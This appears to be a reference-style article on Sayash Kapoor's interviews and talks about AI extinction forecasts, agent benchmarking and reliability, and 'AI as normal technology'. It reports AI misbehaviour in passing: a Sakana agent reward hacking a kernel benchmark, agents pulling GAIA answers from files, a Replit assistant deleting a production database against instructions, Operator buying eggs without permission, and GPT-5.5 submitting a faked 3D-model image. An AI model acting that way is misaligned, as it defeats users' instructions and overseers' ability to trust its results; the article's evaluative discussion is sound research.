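# Sayash Kapoor's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI risk

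## 2024: AI Snake Oil and the case against extinction probabilities

Sayash Kapoor is a computer scientist who studies how well artificial intelligence (AI) systems work and what governments should do about them. He wrote most of his best-known work with Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton University. Their work together includes the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which treats AI as a powerful but ordinary general-purpose technology, and a newsletter that has used both titles. Since 2024, Kapoor has argued in interviews, podcasts and talks that much of the public debate about AI's dangers rests on weak evidence. Some of his critics, who think advanced AI could kill everyone, reply that waiting for strong evidence adds to the danger.

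According to his curriculum vitae (2025), Kapoor earned a degree from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, then worked on integrity as a software engineer at Facebook in London from July 2019 to December 2020. There he built machine-learning models against Covid-19 misinformation and non-consensual intimate images. He began his doctorate at Princeton in January 2021. He and Narayanan published work on the errors that make AI-based science fail to reproduce, and they wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas about whether institutions can legitimately use predictive algorithms to make decisions about people. In September 2023 *Time* jointly named Kapoor and Narayanan to its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI (Gilpin 2023, *PU Professor and His Graduate Student Join List of Most Influential People*).

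Kapoor was a doctoral candidate during all of his 2024 appearances and had finished the degree by November 2026. According to his Princeton University biography, his next post is an assistant professorship at UC Berkeley's School of Information, and he is a founder of STABL, a non-profit that researches how societies can adapt to advanced AI. He writes on his homepage that he will start at Berkeley in autumn 2027.

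### Predictive and generative AI

Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI snake oil" to mean AI that does not and cannot work as its sellers claim. They distinguish mainly between generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and predictive AI, which companies sell as a way to forecast what individuals will do. Both are called "AI", so the visible progress of chatbots can make predictive products seem more credible, even though the two have little in common. In the book, they criticize predictive AI most heavily.

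Hiring software is the clearest example. A company that gets hundreds or thousands of applications for a job buys a tool that scores the candidates and narrows them to ten. In a joint interview with Kapoor, published when *AI Snake Oil* came out (Hendrix, 2024), Narayanan called many of these tools elaborate random number generators. He said they sell anyway because they give an overwhelmed personnel department a shortlist and an excuse for it, so broken AI appeals to broken institutions. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter can read the result, but an employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, so a tool no better than a lottery can stay in use for years.

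Kapoor spent much of his time in that interview correcting the impression left by the book's title. When Hendrix asked who should read the book, he replied that he and Narayanan were "pretty optimistic about some types of uses for AI", especially in knowledge work. In social media moderation, he said, software is already good at detecting what is in an image, such as nudity, and he expected it to improve. But deciding what speech a platform should allow is a question of values, and he expected people to keep making those decisions for the foreseeable future. He was more critical of watermarking AI-generated text, a remedy then popular in Washington. Companies had promised the White House they would use it against misinformation, but Kapoor said it could not work even if misinformation were a purely technical problem, because attackers can easily get around most watermarks. He was more favorable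 toward proposed rules on deepfakes and non-consensual pornography, where the harm clearly comes from AI.

He also told Hendrix that a peer reviewer had objected to the book's optimism and asked why it took any position on the future. He answered that AI was near a tipping point in its adoption, and that most people have some say in how they use it and what it becomes. He said people had resisted harmful uses in their own communities and found creative uses for models they could run themselves. He named no cases, and this was more a statement of hope than a finding. But it shows that in 2024 he was some distance from dismissing AI in general.

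### Three grounds for a probability

On 28 July 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released *How seriously should we take AI X-risk?*, a fifty-minute interview with Kapoor. Roughly the first fourteen minutes dealt with existential risk, or x-risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Kapoor was defending *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that he and Narayanan had just published in their newsletter. Much of the rest of the interview was about how to test AI agents.

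Narayanan and Kapoor argued against basing policy on p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They wrote that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on the number without first asking where it came from. They wanted policymakers to ask the same of anyone who offers a 10% chance of extinction from AI. Their argument rests on the view that a legitimate government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would impose a sacrifice on the people and firms that stand to gain from open models, and they could fairly ask what justified it. Narayanan and Kapoor did not object to x-risk forecasting as an academic exercise or as a guide to a company's own decisions.

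Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past frequencies, to a theory of how the event comes about, or to personal judgement. Insurers use past frequencies, estimating a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might shift the estimate by about a fifth, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events, though Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher they quote, could still treat a Greek exit from the euro as one more failed negotiation or one more forced currency conversion. For extinction through AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears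 on the two things a forecaster most needs to know, whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

Scientists can estimate the probability of an event without past cases if they have a good enough theory, as they do for asteroid impacts. No one has seen an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones, so they can fit a curve that relates an impact's energy to its frequency and extend it to energies nobody has observed. They can use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate the energy needed to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. If λ is the expected number of impacts per year above that threshold, the chance of a catastrophe over T years is about λT, as long as λT is small. Any of these steps could be wrong, but other scientists can check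 them.

There is no such curve or threshold for AI. There is no long record of small AI takeovers from which to extrapolate to a large one, and the unknowns concern technical progress and government, which are not physical processes like asteroid impacts. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call those assumptions far more tenuous than the ones behind the asteroid figures, and even a correct estimate would leave open whether people would lose control. A reader commented under the essay that the asteroid figure has a natural baseline, the risk if humanity does nothing, whereas AI poses no risk unless people build it. The companies that build it also work on making it controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. It is therefore unclear what course of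 action a p(doom) is conditional on.

That leaves judgement, or what the essay's authors call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022 and which they consider the most careful exercise of its kind up to that time. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

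| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that a high estimate among the experts and a low one among the superforecasters differ by a factor of at least a hundred. That comparison uses figures from opposite ends of the table; the medians differ by a factor of about eight. Their better evidence is that few participants in the tournament changed their minds, though the organisers paid them for persuading others, and that the written rationales contained hardly any quantitative models. Participants speculated, much as other people do, about machines that persuade their operators to hand over control, or that seek resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

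### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record, which might justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained numbers on other questions, does not justify trusting them on extinction. They argue that elections are so unlike extinction that skill at predicting them is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They also give a mathematical reason. Suppose the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always states the true probability, and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but the two differ only on the one event in a hundred whose true probability is under 1%, and the difference in expected score on those events is tiny.

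G never gives a probability below ε = 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, the average difference between F's and G's scores is on the order of ε², while each forecaster's scores have a variance of about 0.1. Detecting such a small difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which penalises the squared error, the difference shrinks to the order of ε³ and the number of forecasts needed grows to the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

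This is too strong. In their set-up F and G forecast different events, so chance overwhelms the comparison. If both answer the same questions, most of the noise cancels, and about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough under either score. Far fewer are needed if all the questions concern very rare events. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events expects three of them to happen, and if 1% were right there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. So a habit of exaggerating rare risks can be detected by asking about enough of them. Their original objection still applies to extinction, though, because good results on 300 other unlikely events would not tell anyone much about it.

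They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone with a wide range of guesses has a reason to report one near the top. These mechanisms are plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how much any of them raises the estimates.

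Kapoor and Narayanan see a danger in governments using these probabilities for expected-value reasoning, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. In a world of eight billion people, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% gives an expected loss of about 30 million lives, and the AI experts' 3% gives 240 million. If the calculation includes all the people who might ever be born, the risk outweighs everything else at almost any probability. This is why they compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Either median would justify drastic measures under this reasoning, so the gap between the two groups matters less than whether any figure in the table is sound enough to use in the calculation.

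Narayanan and Kapoor did want forecasts of things like AI's economic effects or its scores on tests of practical tasks, because forecasters can build a track record on those. But they also used a p(doom) number themselves. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would accept for the label, which implies a limit of about 0.015%.

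Kapoor made the case to a less technical audience in September 2024, in the *AI Snake Oil* episode of Tech Policy Podcast, a show from the think tank TechFreedom. The episode's topic list summarizes the argument about p(doom) as "your guess is as good as anyone's". The episode also covered the book's material on predictive AI, including human beings as "freakishly chaotic creatures", the role of luck in life, and the gaming of AI with "invisible ink", presumably the trick of hiding keywords in white text on a CV. Pairing the two subjects makes the argument easy to follow, because both concern the limits of forecasting what people will do, but it obscures the fact that only one kind of prediction can be tested. An employer could test a hiring tool by taking on some applicants at random and comparing the results, and the complaint about such tools is that they perform badly. Nobody can run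 such a test on a p(doom), so the complaint there is that no one can tell how accurate it is. TechFreedom's summary also lists Kapoor as discussing the "incoherence" of precise p(doom) predictions, a stronger charge than he and Narayanan had made in writing.

### The Bayesian rebuttal

Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, criticised the interview point by point in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* on 5 August 2024. Shapira (2024) accused Kapoor of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". For a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, which requires a starting estimate and a rule for revising it as evidence comes in, but no repeated trials. On that view, everyone who has an opinion about AI and extinction already has a probability, whether or not they state it, and it is a mistake to demand past frequencies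 or a physical model.

Shapira referred his audience to a fuller defence, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten before Kapoor's essay appeared. Alexander argued first that numbers make communication clearer. An expert who calls a Mars landing before 2050 unlikely might mean 5% or 25%, a space agency would plan differently for each, and giving the number avoids a string of follow-up questions. He then separated a probability from the amount of knowledge behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin weighted in an unknown direction, or an unknown process whose two outcomes are labelled "heads" and "tails" at random. The number gives the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Third, he argued that such probabilities are useful in practice.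 When Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, gives a 17% chance that a president will face impeachment, an oil trader who relies on that figure will do better over time than one who picks a number at random. Alexander put his own probability that AI destroys humanity before 2100 at 20%. He granted that people should hold such figures more lightly than figures about Mars or impeachment, but said a number was still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

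Kapoor and Narayanan answered Alexander in a note at the end of their essay and largely agreed with him. They accepted that one can give a probability to a unique event, and said their objection was empirical and concerned only public policy. In their view, these particular forecasts are unreliable and lack justification, though in theory that could change. So Shapira's charge, at least as he summed it up, is mostly against a position Kapoor does not hold, though a phrase like "feelings dressed up as numbers" makes that misreading easy.

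A real disagreement remains over forecasts of extinction. Samotsvety's 17% is credible because the team has answered many similar questions and its answers have been checked against what happened. No one has such a record on extinction, so Alexander's practical argument does not apply there, and he is left with the argument that numbers communicate clearly. That is a good reason for a scientist to state a number but a poor reason for a government to base a law on it. The amount of evidence behind a 50% estimate also matters when a decision can wait. A gambler who must bet once, right now, should treat the fair coin and the unknown process alike, but one who can wait should study the unknown process first.

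Other people who take such probabilities seriously disagree about their use. Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to the essay later that August in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argued that stated probabilities make forecasters accountable, since others can see who keeps getting AI progress right, and that they work well alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Her point is strongest for the milestones that Kapoor also wanted people to forecast. In *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, a writer who generally favours quantifying uncertainty maintains that a p(doom) of 15% differs in structure from the probability that a bridge will collapse. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears AI more than Kapoor does and is perhaps the best-known advocate of the view that it will kill everyone,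 has complained about people trading these figures. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records. Despite such complaints, researchers and commentators were still offering estimates in 2026. They included the economist Noah Smith, who raised his about tenfold before appearing on Doom Debates, as Shapira advertised in *this top economists pdoom just shot*, and Shapira himself, who stood at 50% in *living with a 50 pdoom liron shapira*.

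### If the evidence comes too late

Waiting to learn more is sensible only if waiting is safe. Kapoor and Narayanan write in the opening lines of their essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act, and MLST repeated the point when introducing the interview. Their first answer is that governments cannot treat every conceivable catastrophe as urgent, and they point out that no government worries much about alien invasion. The comparison is weak because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people, while no company is trying to bring about an alien invasion.

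Their second answer is better. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of possible risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence. They reject restricting AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

Aryeh Englander, a reader who accepted much of the case against the forecasts, saw the problem with that last claim. In a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, he asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. He also suggested that a policy that should help even when the risk is negligible should also help when it is high.

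Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to a reply in a footnote to the essay, which explains why they looked only for reasons the estimates might be too high. They wrote that the burden of proof falls on the people who cite the estimates, because those people want to limit others' freedom. Many people would accept that as a political principle, but it does not make the risk any smaller, and it works best where a government that waits can correct its mistake afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restrictions would backfire, but they gave no argument for this in July 2024 and promised to provide one in a later essay.

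## 2024 to 2026: talks on how AI agents are tested

About 27 minutes into the July 2024 interview, MLST and Kapoor turned from extinction to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. The rest of the conversation followed the main topics of *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), which Kapoor had just published. In it, he and his colleagues questioned how researchers got high scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks used to compare AI systems. He and Narayanan had similarly questioned how forecasters arrived at their numbers in the essay on p(doom).

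### Cost, baselines and shortcuts

A language model can answer the same question differently on each try, so anyone who can recognise a right answer can raise a score by trying again. Kapoor and colleagues cited AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from almost nothing on the first attempt to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. They wanted researchers to report cost alongside accuracy because a high score may only mean that someone paid for more attempts.

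Kapoor and colleagues re-ran three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with deliberately simple baselines. The agents debugged their code, searched through alternatives or "reflected" on their mistakes. One baseline, "warming", asked GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, and raised the randomness setting a little each time. None of the elaborate agents was significantly more accurate than warming. Two of them, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more, and the third, LATS, cost over fifty times more. Nobody had tried such simple baselines first, though many researchers believed that planning and reflection explained the agents' high scores. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether such techniques would help on harder problems. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result explains why Kapoor kept asking about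 baselines.

An agent can also score well by exploiting the test. WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab, and in 2024 an agent called STeP led its ranking with a score of 35.8%. STeP's developers had written rules for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, the agent found a Reddit user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the site's address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the benchmark for holding back no unseen tasks. They didn't accuse the developers of cheating, since the developers had set out to solve known tasks. Of the 17 agent benchmarks Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, only five had, or planned to have, suitable hidden test material.

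They thought benchmarks could also make agents look worse than they are. Most tests leave an agent to work alone, while in practice people correct it as it goes. In an experiment they cite, simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

### The AI Engineer talk

In February 2025, Kapoor presented these arguments to agent developers in a 20-minute talk at the AI Engineer Summit in New York, *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, 2025). He first acknowledged that agents already work in narrow roles, as parts of products like ChatGPT. He then described products and claims that had fallen short.

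DoNotPay claimed to automate a lawyer's work, and the US Federal Trade Commission fined it over false claims about performance. It is snake oil in the book's sense. Evaluators found that legal research tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw hallucinated in roughly a sixth to a third of cases, sometimes inventing paragraphs and sometimes reversing the meaning of a source. These tools are right most of the time, but a lawyer can't tell which answers are wrong without checking them all. Most of the talk was about problems of this second kind.

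He also addressed claims that agents could automate science. His group at Princeton had built CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. That is far easier than doing new research, and the best agents at the time succeeded on fewer than 40% of papers. Kapoor thought even this could save researchers a lot of time, but it was a long way from automating their jobs.

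He also described an agent from Sakana AI that had supposedly made CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's chips, up to 150 times faster. A comparison with the hardware's known limits exposed the error, because the claimed speed was 30 times the theoretical maximum of the H100 chip. The agent had found a way to collect its reward without speeding up the code, which researchers call reward hacking.

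Cost came up again with CORE-Bench, where Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1 got about the same results, but Claude cost $57 to run and o1 cost $664. Kapoor also complained that investors were valuing companies by their benchmark scores. One such company was Cognition, whose coding agent, Devin, completed only three of the 20 tasks that the research lab Answer.AI gave it over a month. Kapoor wanted experts in each field to revise the tests as they learned what mattered. He also wanted agents compared on many benchmarks at once, and his group was building a public ranking to do that. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) later reported 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than two dollars a run.

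### Capability, reliability and nines

Near the end of the talk, Kapoor distinguished capability, which is what a system can do at least once in many attempts, from reliability, which is whether it gets the right result every time. His example was an assistant that orders food correctly 80% of the time. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts and a p^k chance of succeeding every time. Over five orders, the assistant is almost certain to get at least one right (99.97%), which is enough for a demonstration, but it has only a 33% chance of getting all five right, which is what a customer needs.

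Engineers count reliability in "nines", so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.999% is five. Kapoor told his audience that their job was to get from about 90% to something like five nines. The difference is large for agents because their tasks have many steps. If a task has ten independent steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 99.9% per step, all ten succeed about 99% of the time.

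In real work the steps are not independent, and an agent that notices a mistake can often fix it. If an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps catches every failure and retries once, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 35%. But that requires a check that never fails, and Kapoor warned that checks do fail. HumanEval's tests sometimes pass incorrect code, so an agent that keeps trying until something passes becomes more likely to return a wrong answer. He compared this to ENIAC, an early computer whose thousands of vacuum tubes failed so often that it was unavailable half the time until its engineers concentrated on reliability.

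### Measuring reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) offers a way to measure the reliability Kapoor had discussed a year earlier. It takes four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, and splits them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers test it |
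|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, actions and cost each time | Run every task five times |
| Robustness | Accuracy holds when conditions change | Make tools fail, change data formats, reword instructions |
| Predictability | Agent's confidence matches its success | Ask the agent how sure it is after each task |
| Safety | Few broken rules, limited harm | Have a language model review the agent's actions |

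They designed the metrics so that a more accurate agent would not automatically score as more reliable. Robustness, for example, is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Outcome consistency on a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the 0.85 of an agent with 80% accuracy. Scoring consistent failure highly makes sense for a business, which can give people the tasks that an agent always fails.

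The February version covered 14 models. The current one covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers gave them 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They dropped 24 other airline tasks in which an earlier team had found errors. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Recent models were clearly better at following rules and at giving realistic confidence levels. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

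Kapoor later told the podcast AI Summer that reliability was improving four to ten times more slowly than average accuracy. That ratio can be misleading because the two scores start from very different places. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even the three least accurate agents already get the maximum score of 1.00 for coping with tool faults, so they can't improve on that measure.

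In *New Paper*, a newsletter post about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that a straight line through their data would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this because they think each new nine of reliability (going from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) will be about as hard to gain as the one before. They also think that high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines, or 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. Both are reasonable guesses, but the experiments don't test either.

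The group has also had to correct its work. Its original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Scores ranged from 30% to 75% in February and now range from 55% to 87% on the tracker, though the set of models and the test software also changed. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they had access to and from websites that host them. Kapoor had criticised this kind of shortcut in 2024. After the fixes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

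### Which risks unreliability reduces

Most of the dangers in this work come from agents that fail at legitimate jobs. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database in July 2025, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. They also mention OpenAI's Operator, which bought eggs for $31.43 without permission when a journalist had asked it to find cheap ones. Kapoor and his co-authors propose ordinary engineering remedies, such as human approval, minimum scores before release and incident reports. Kapoor also came to cite the gap between capability and reliability as one reason businesses adopt AI slowly.

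It is a much weaker answer to people who fear that AI will escape human control. Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks and alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend). They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent". Greater reliability would make such an agent more dangerous.

Unreliability also offers little protection when one success is enough. Someone trying to break into a computer network can try again and usually knows when an attempt has worked. If an agent succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of getting in at least once in a hundred attempts. Kapoor's distinction between capability and reliability implies that capability is the more important measure in such cases, and AlphaCode's million retries show how much a weak system can achieve through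 repeated attempts.

### Freelance work as a later check

The talks also need checking against how fast agents have improved since. The best test of that improvement is the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025), which meets several of Kapoor's demands. It has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human reviewers compare an agent's work with a professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Half of the projects took the professionals more than 11.5 hours.

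The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that the model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3%. The best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, so examples like Devin completing three tasks out of 20 no longer show what current agents can do.

Part of the July gain came from the system around the model. The testers added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs, which is close to the engineering Kapoor had called for. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals, so the comparison was unfair by his 2024 standard.

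The index measures average success on long, realistic projects, not reliability. An agent could score 41.3% by doing the same 99 projects well every time, or by having a 41.3% chance of success on each of the 240. A client could safely give the first agent those 99 projects, but would have to check everything the second one did. The score also doesn't show whether an agent can detect its own failures. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model. AI reviewers, which the testers tried in place of people, overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

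Still, agents can't finish long jobs without getting most of the steps right. If every project were a chain of fifty independent, equally difficult steps, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean that the error rate per step had fallen from about 7.1% to 1.8%. This crude model shows how a modest gain in reliability, about six-tenths of a nine, can produce a large increase in completed work. A slow rise in reliability scores is therefore poor evidence that agents' practical abilities will also rise slowly.

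The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Princeton's tracker doesn't yet cover any of these models, so it can't show how consistently they would do the same job.

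## April 2025 to January 2026: explaining AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, which combines their doubts about extinction forecasts and the reliability of agents into one account of how AI will change society. They describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and predict that its large economic effects will take decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They call this their median expectation and, in keeping with their views on p(doom), give no probabilities.

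Two weeks earlier, a group that included the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and within about two years becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. Readers paired the two works, and Kapoor spent much of the following year explaining his side. He did so at length on 29 January 2026 in a book talk for the Internet Archive, a digital library. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier asked most of the questions.

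### The word "normal"

Many readers took "normal" to mean unremarkable. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer recalls an interview in which Narayanan seemed to imagine chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI. The writer objects that a machine that makes most of the decisions at Apple isn't normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor addressed the confusion in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that they had never used "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. They pointed out that AI companions and "AI psychosis" had surprised almost everyone, while the election manipulation that many people predicted had not materialised. They said "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. The journalist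 Derek Thompson later listed what "normal" covers in their history of technology, including bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and the early "safety chaos" of American meatpacking and coal mining.

The clarification also makes the thesis harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "almost tautological" and say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Evidence can still count against their more specific claims about how slowly AI will spread and how easily people can control it.

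### The wait for electrified factories

One of Kapoor's favourite examples is the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. He told the Internet Archive audience that it dates from around the 1880s but that the first electrified factories came 40 years later, after owners had learned by trial and error to reorganise the whole factory. The essay gives a more careful version, from the economic historian Paul A. David, in which dynamos were already common during those decades but did little for productivity until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The difference matters for AI because a technology can spread widely and still add little to output for a long time, so the number of people using AI doesn't show how much it adds.

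Kapoor was already interested in this gap before the essay came out. The reading list for his February 2025 conversation on the podcast Utopias includes Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a book about how the spread of a technology shapes competition between countries.

He and Narayanan divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies build products with it; people learn to use the products; and organisations and laws change to suit them. Kapoor's example of the second stage was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which had recently become popular with people who are not programmers. He said that the application had changed, while models had had the underlying ability for three years. This is doubtful, because Devin was also a coding application and had still failed most of its test tasks. Better models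 probably mattered too.

He was more convincing on the last stage. Kapoor hardly writes code by hand any more, but a company whose engineers produce a hundred times as much code still has to review it and find out what its users want. It might need ten times as many product managers. In law, even an AI system that never invented a case could break the rules against practising without a licence. LegalZoom, which gives people simple instructions for filling in forms, has already faced lawsuits under those rules. According to Kapoor, software for searching legal documents raised the cost of litigation because each side used the process to burden the other, sometimes with a truckload of paper.

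He therefore expected any job losses to come over decades. In *Beyond Superintelligence* (2025), a Carnegie India podcast hosted by Nidhi Singh, he cited the lasting demand for radiologists as a sign that AI more often assists people than replaces them. Frazier had also interviewed him that July for *Moving the AGI Goal Posts* (2025), an episode of Lawfare's podcast Scaling Laws. They discussed bottlenecks in adoption and the need for empirical research on them.

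In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and often don't wait for their employers' permission. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures may be right, since "clinical decisions" could cover much more than diagnosis. Neither measures how much doctors rely on the answers.

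The comparison to electricity has a deeper problem, which is that a dynamo couldn't help anyone redesign a factory, whereas AI might plan the new workflow and write its software. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help overcome the barriers to its own adoption, starting inside AI companies, which face little regulation and use their latest models immediately. It also disputes that self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop, are evidence of a speed limit, as the essay argues. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only reflect how much data today's AI needs in order to learn.

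Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits are external to the AI system. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and societies won't let AI developers experiment freely on people, so an AI system cannot overcome these limits by improving its own design. This is plausible for medicine or economic policy but less so for AI research, where most experiments run on computers. In a footnote to the September guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

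### Capability and power

Frazier asked whether the progress since April 2025 had made AI look less normal. Kapoor said he had expected capabilities to keep improving fast, but he rejects the idea that capability alone determines how AI affects the world. He distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to act on its environment. For example, a model capable of making a bank transfer lacks the power to make one if it has no access to an account.

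In the essay, he and Narayanan divide the feared loss of control into two steps: more capable systems gain more power, and powerful systems then escape control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment instead, but Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent it. They would give each system only the access its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and have it shut down automatically when it crosses a danger threshold. Engineers already use all of these methods elsewhere.

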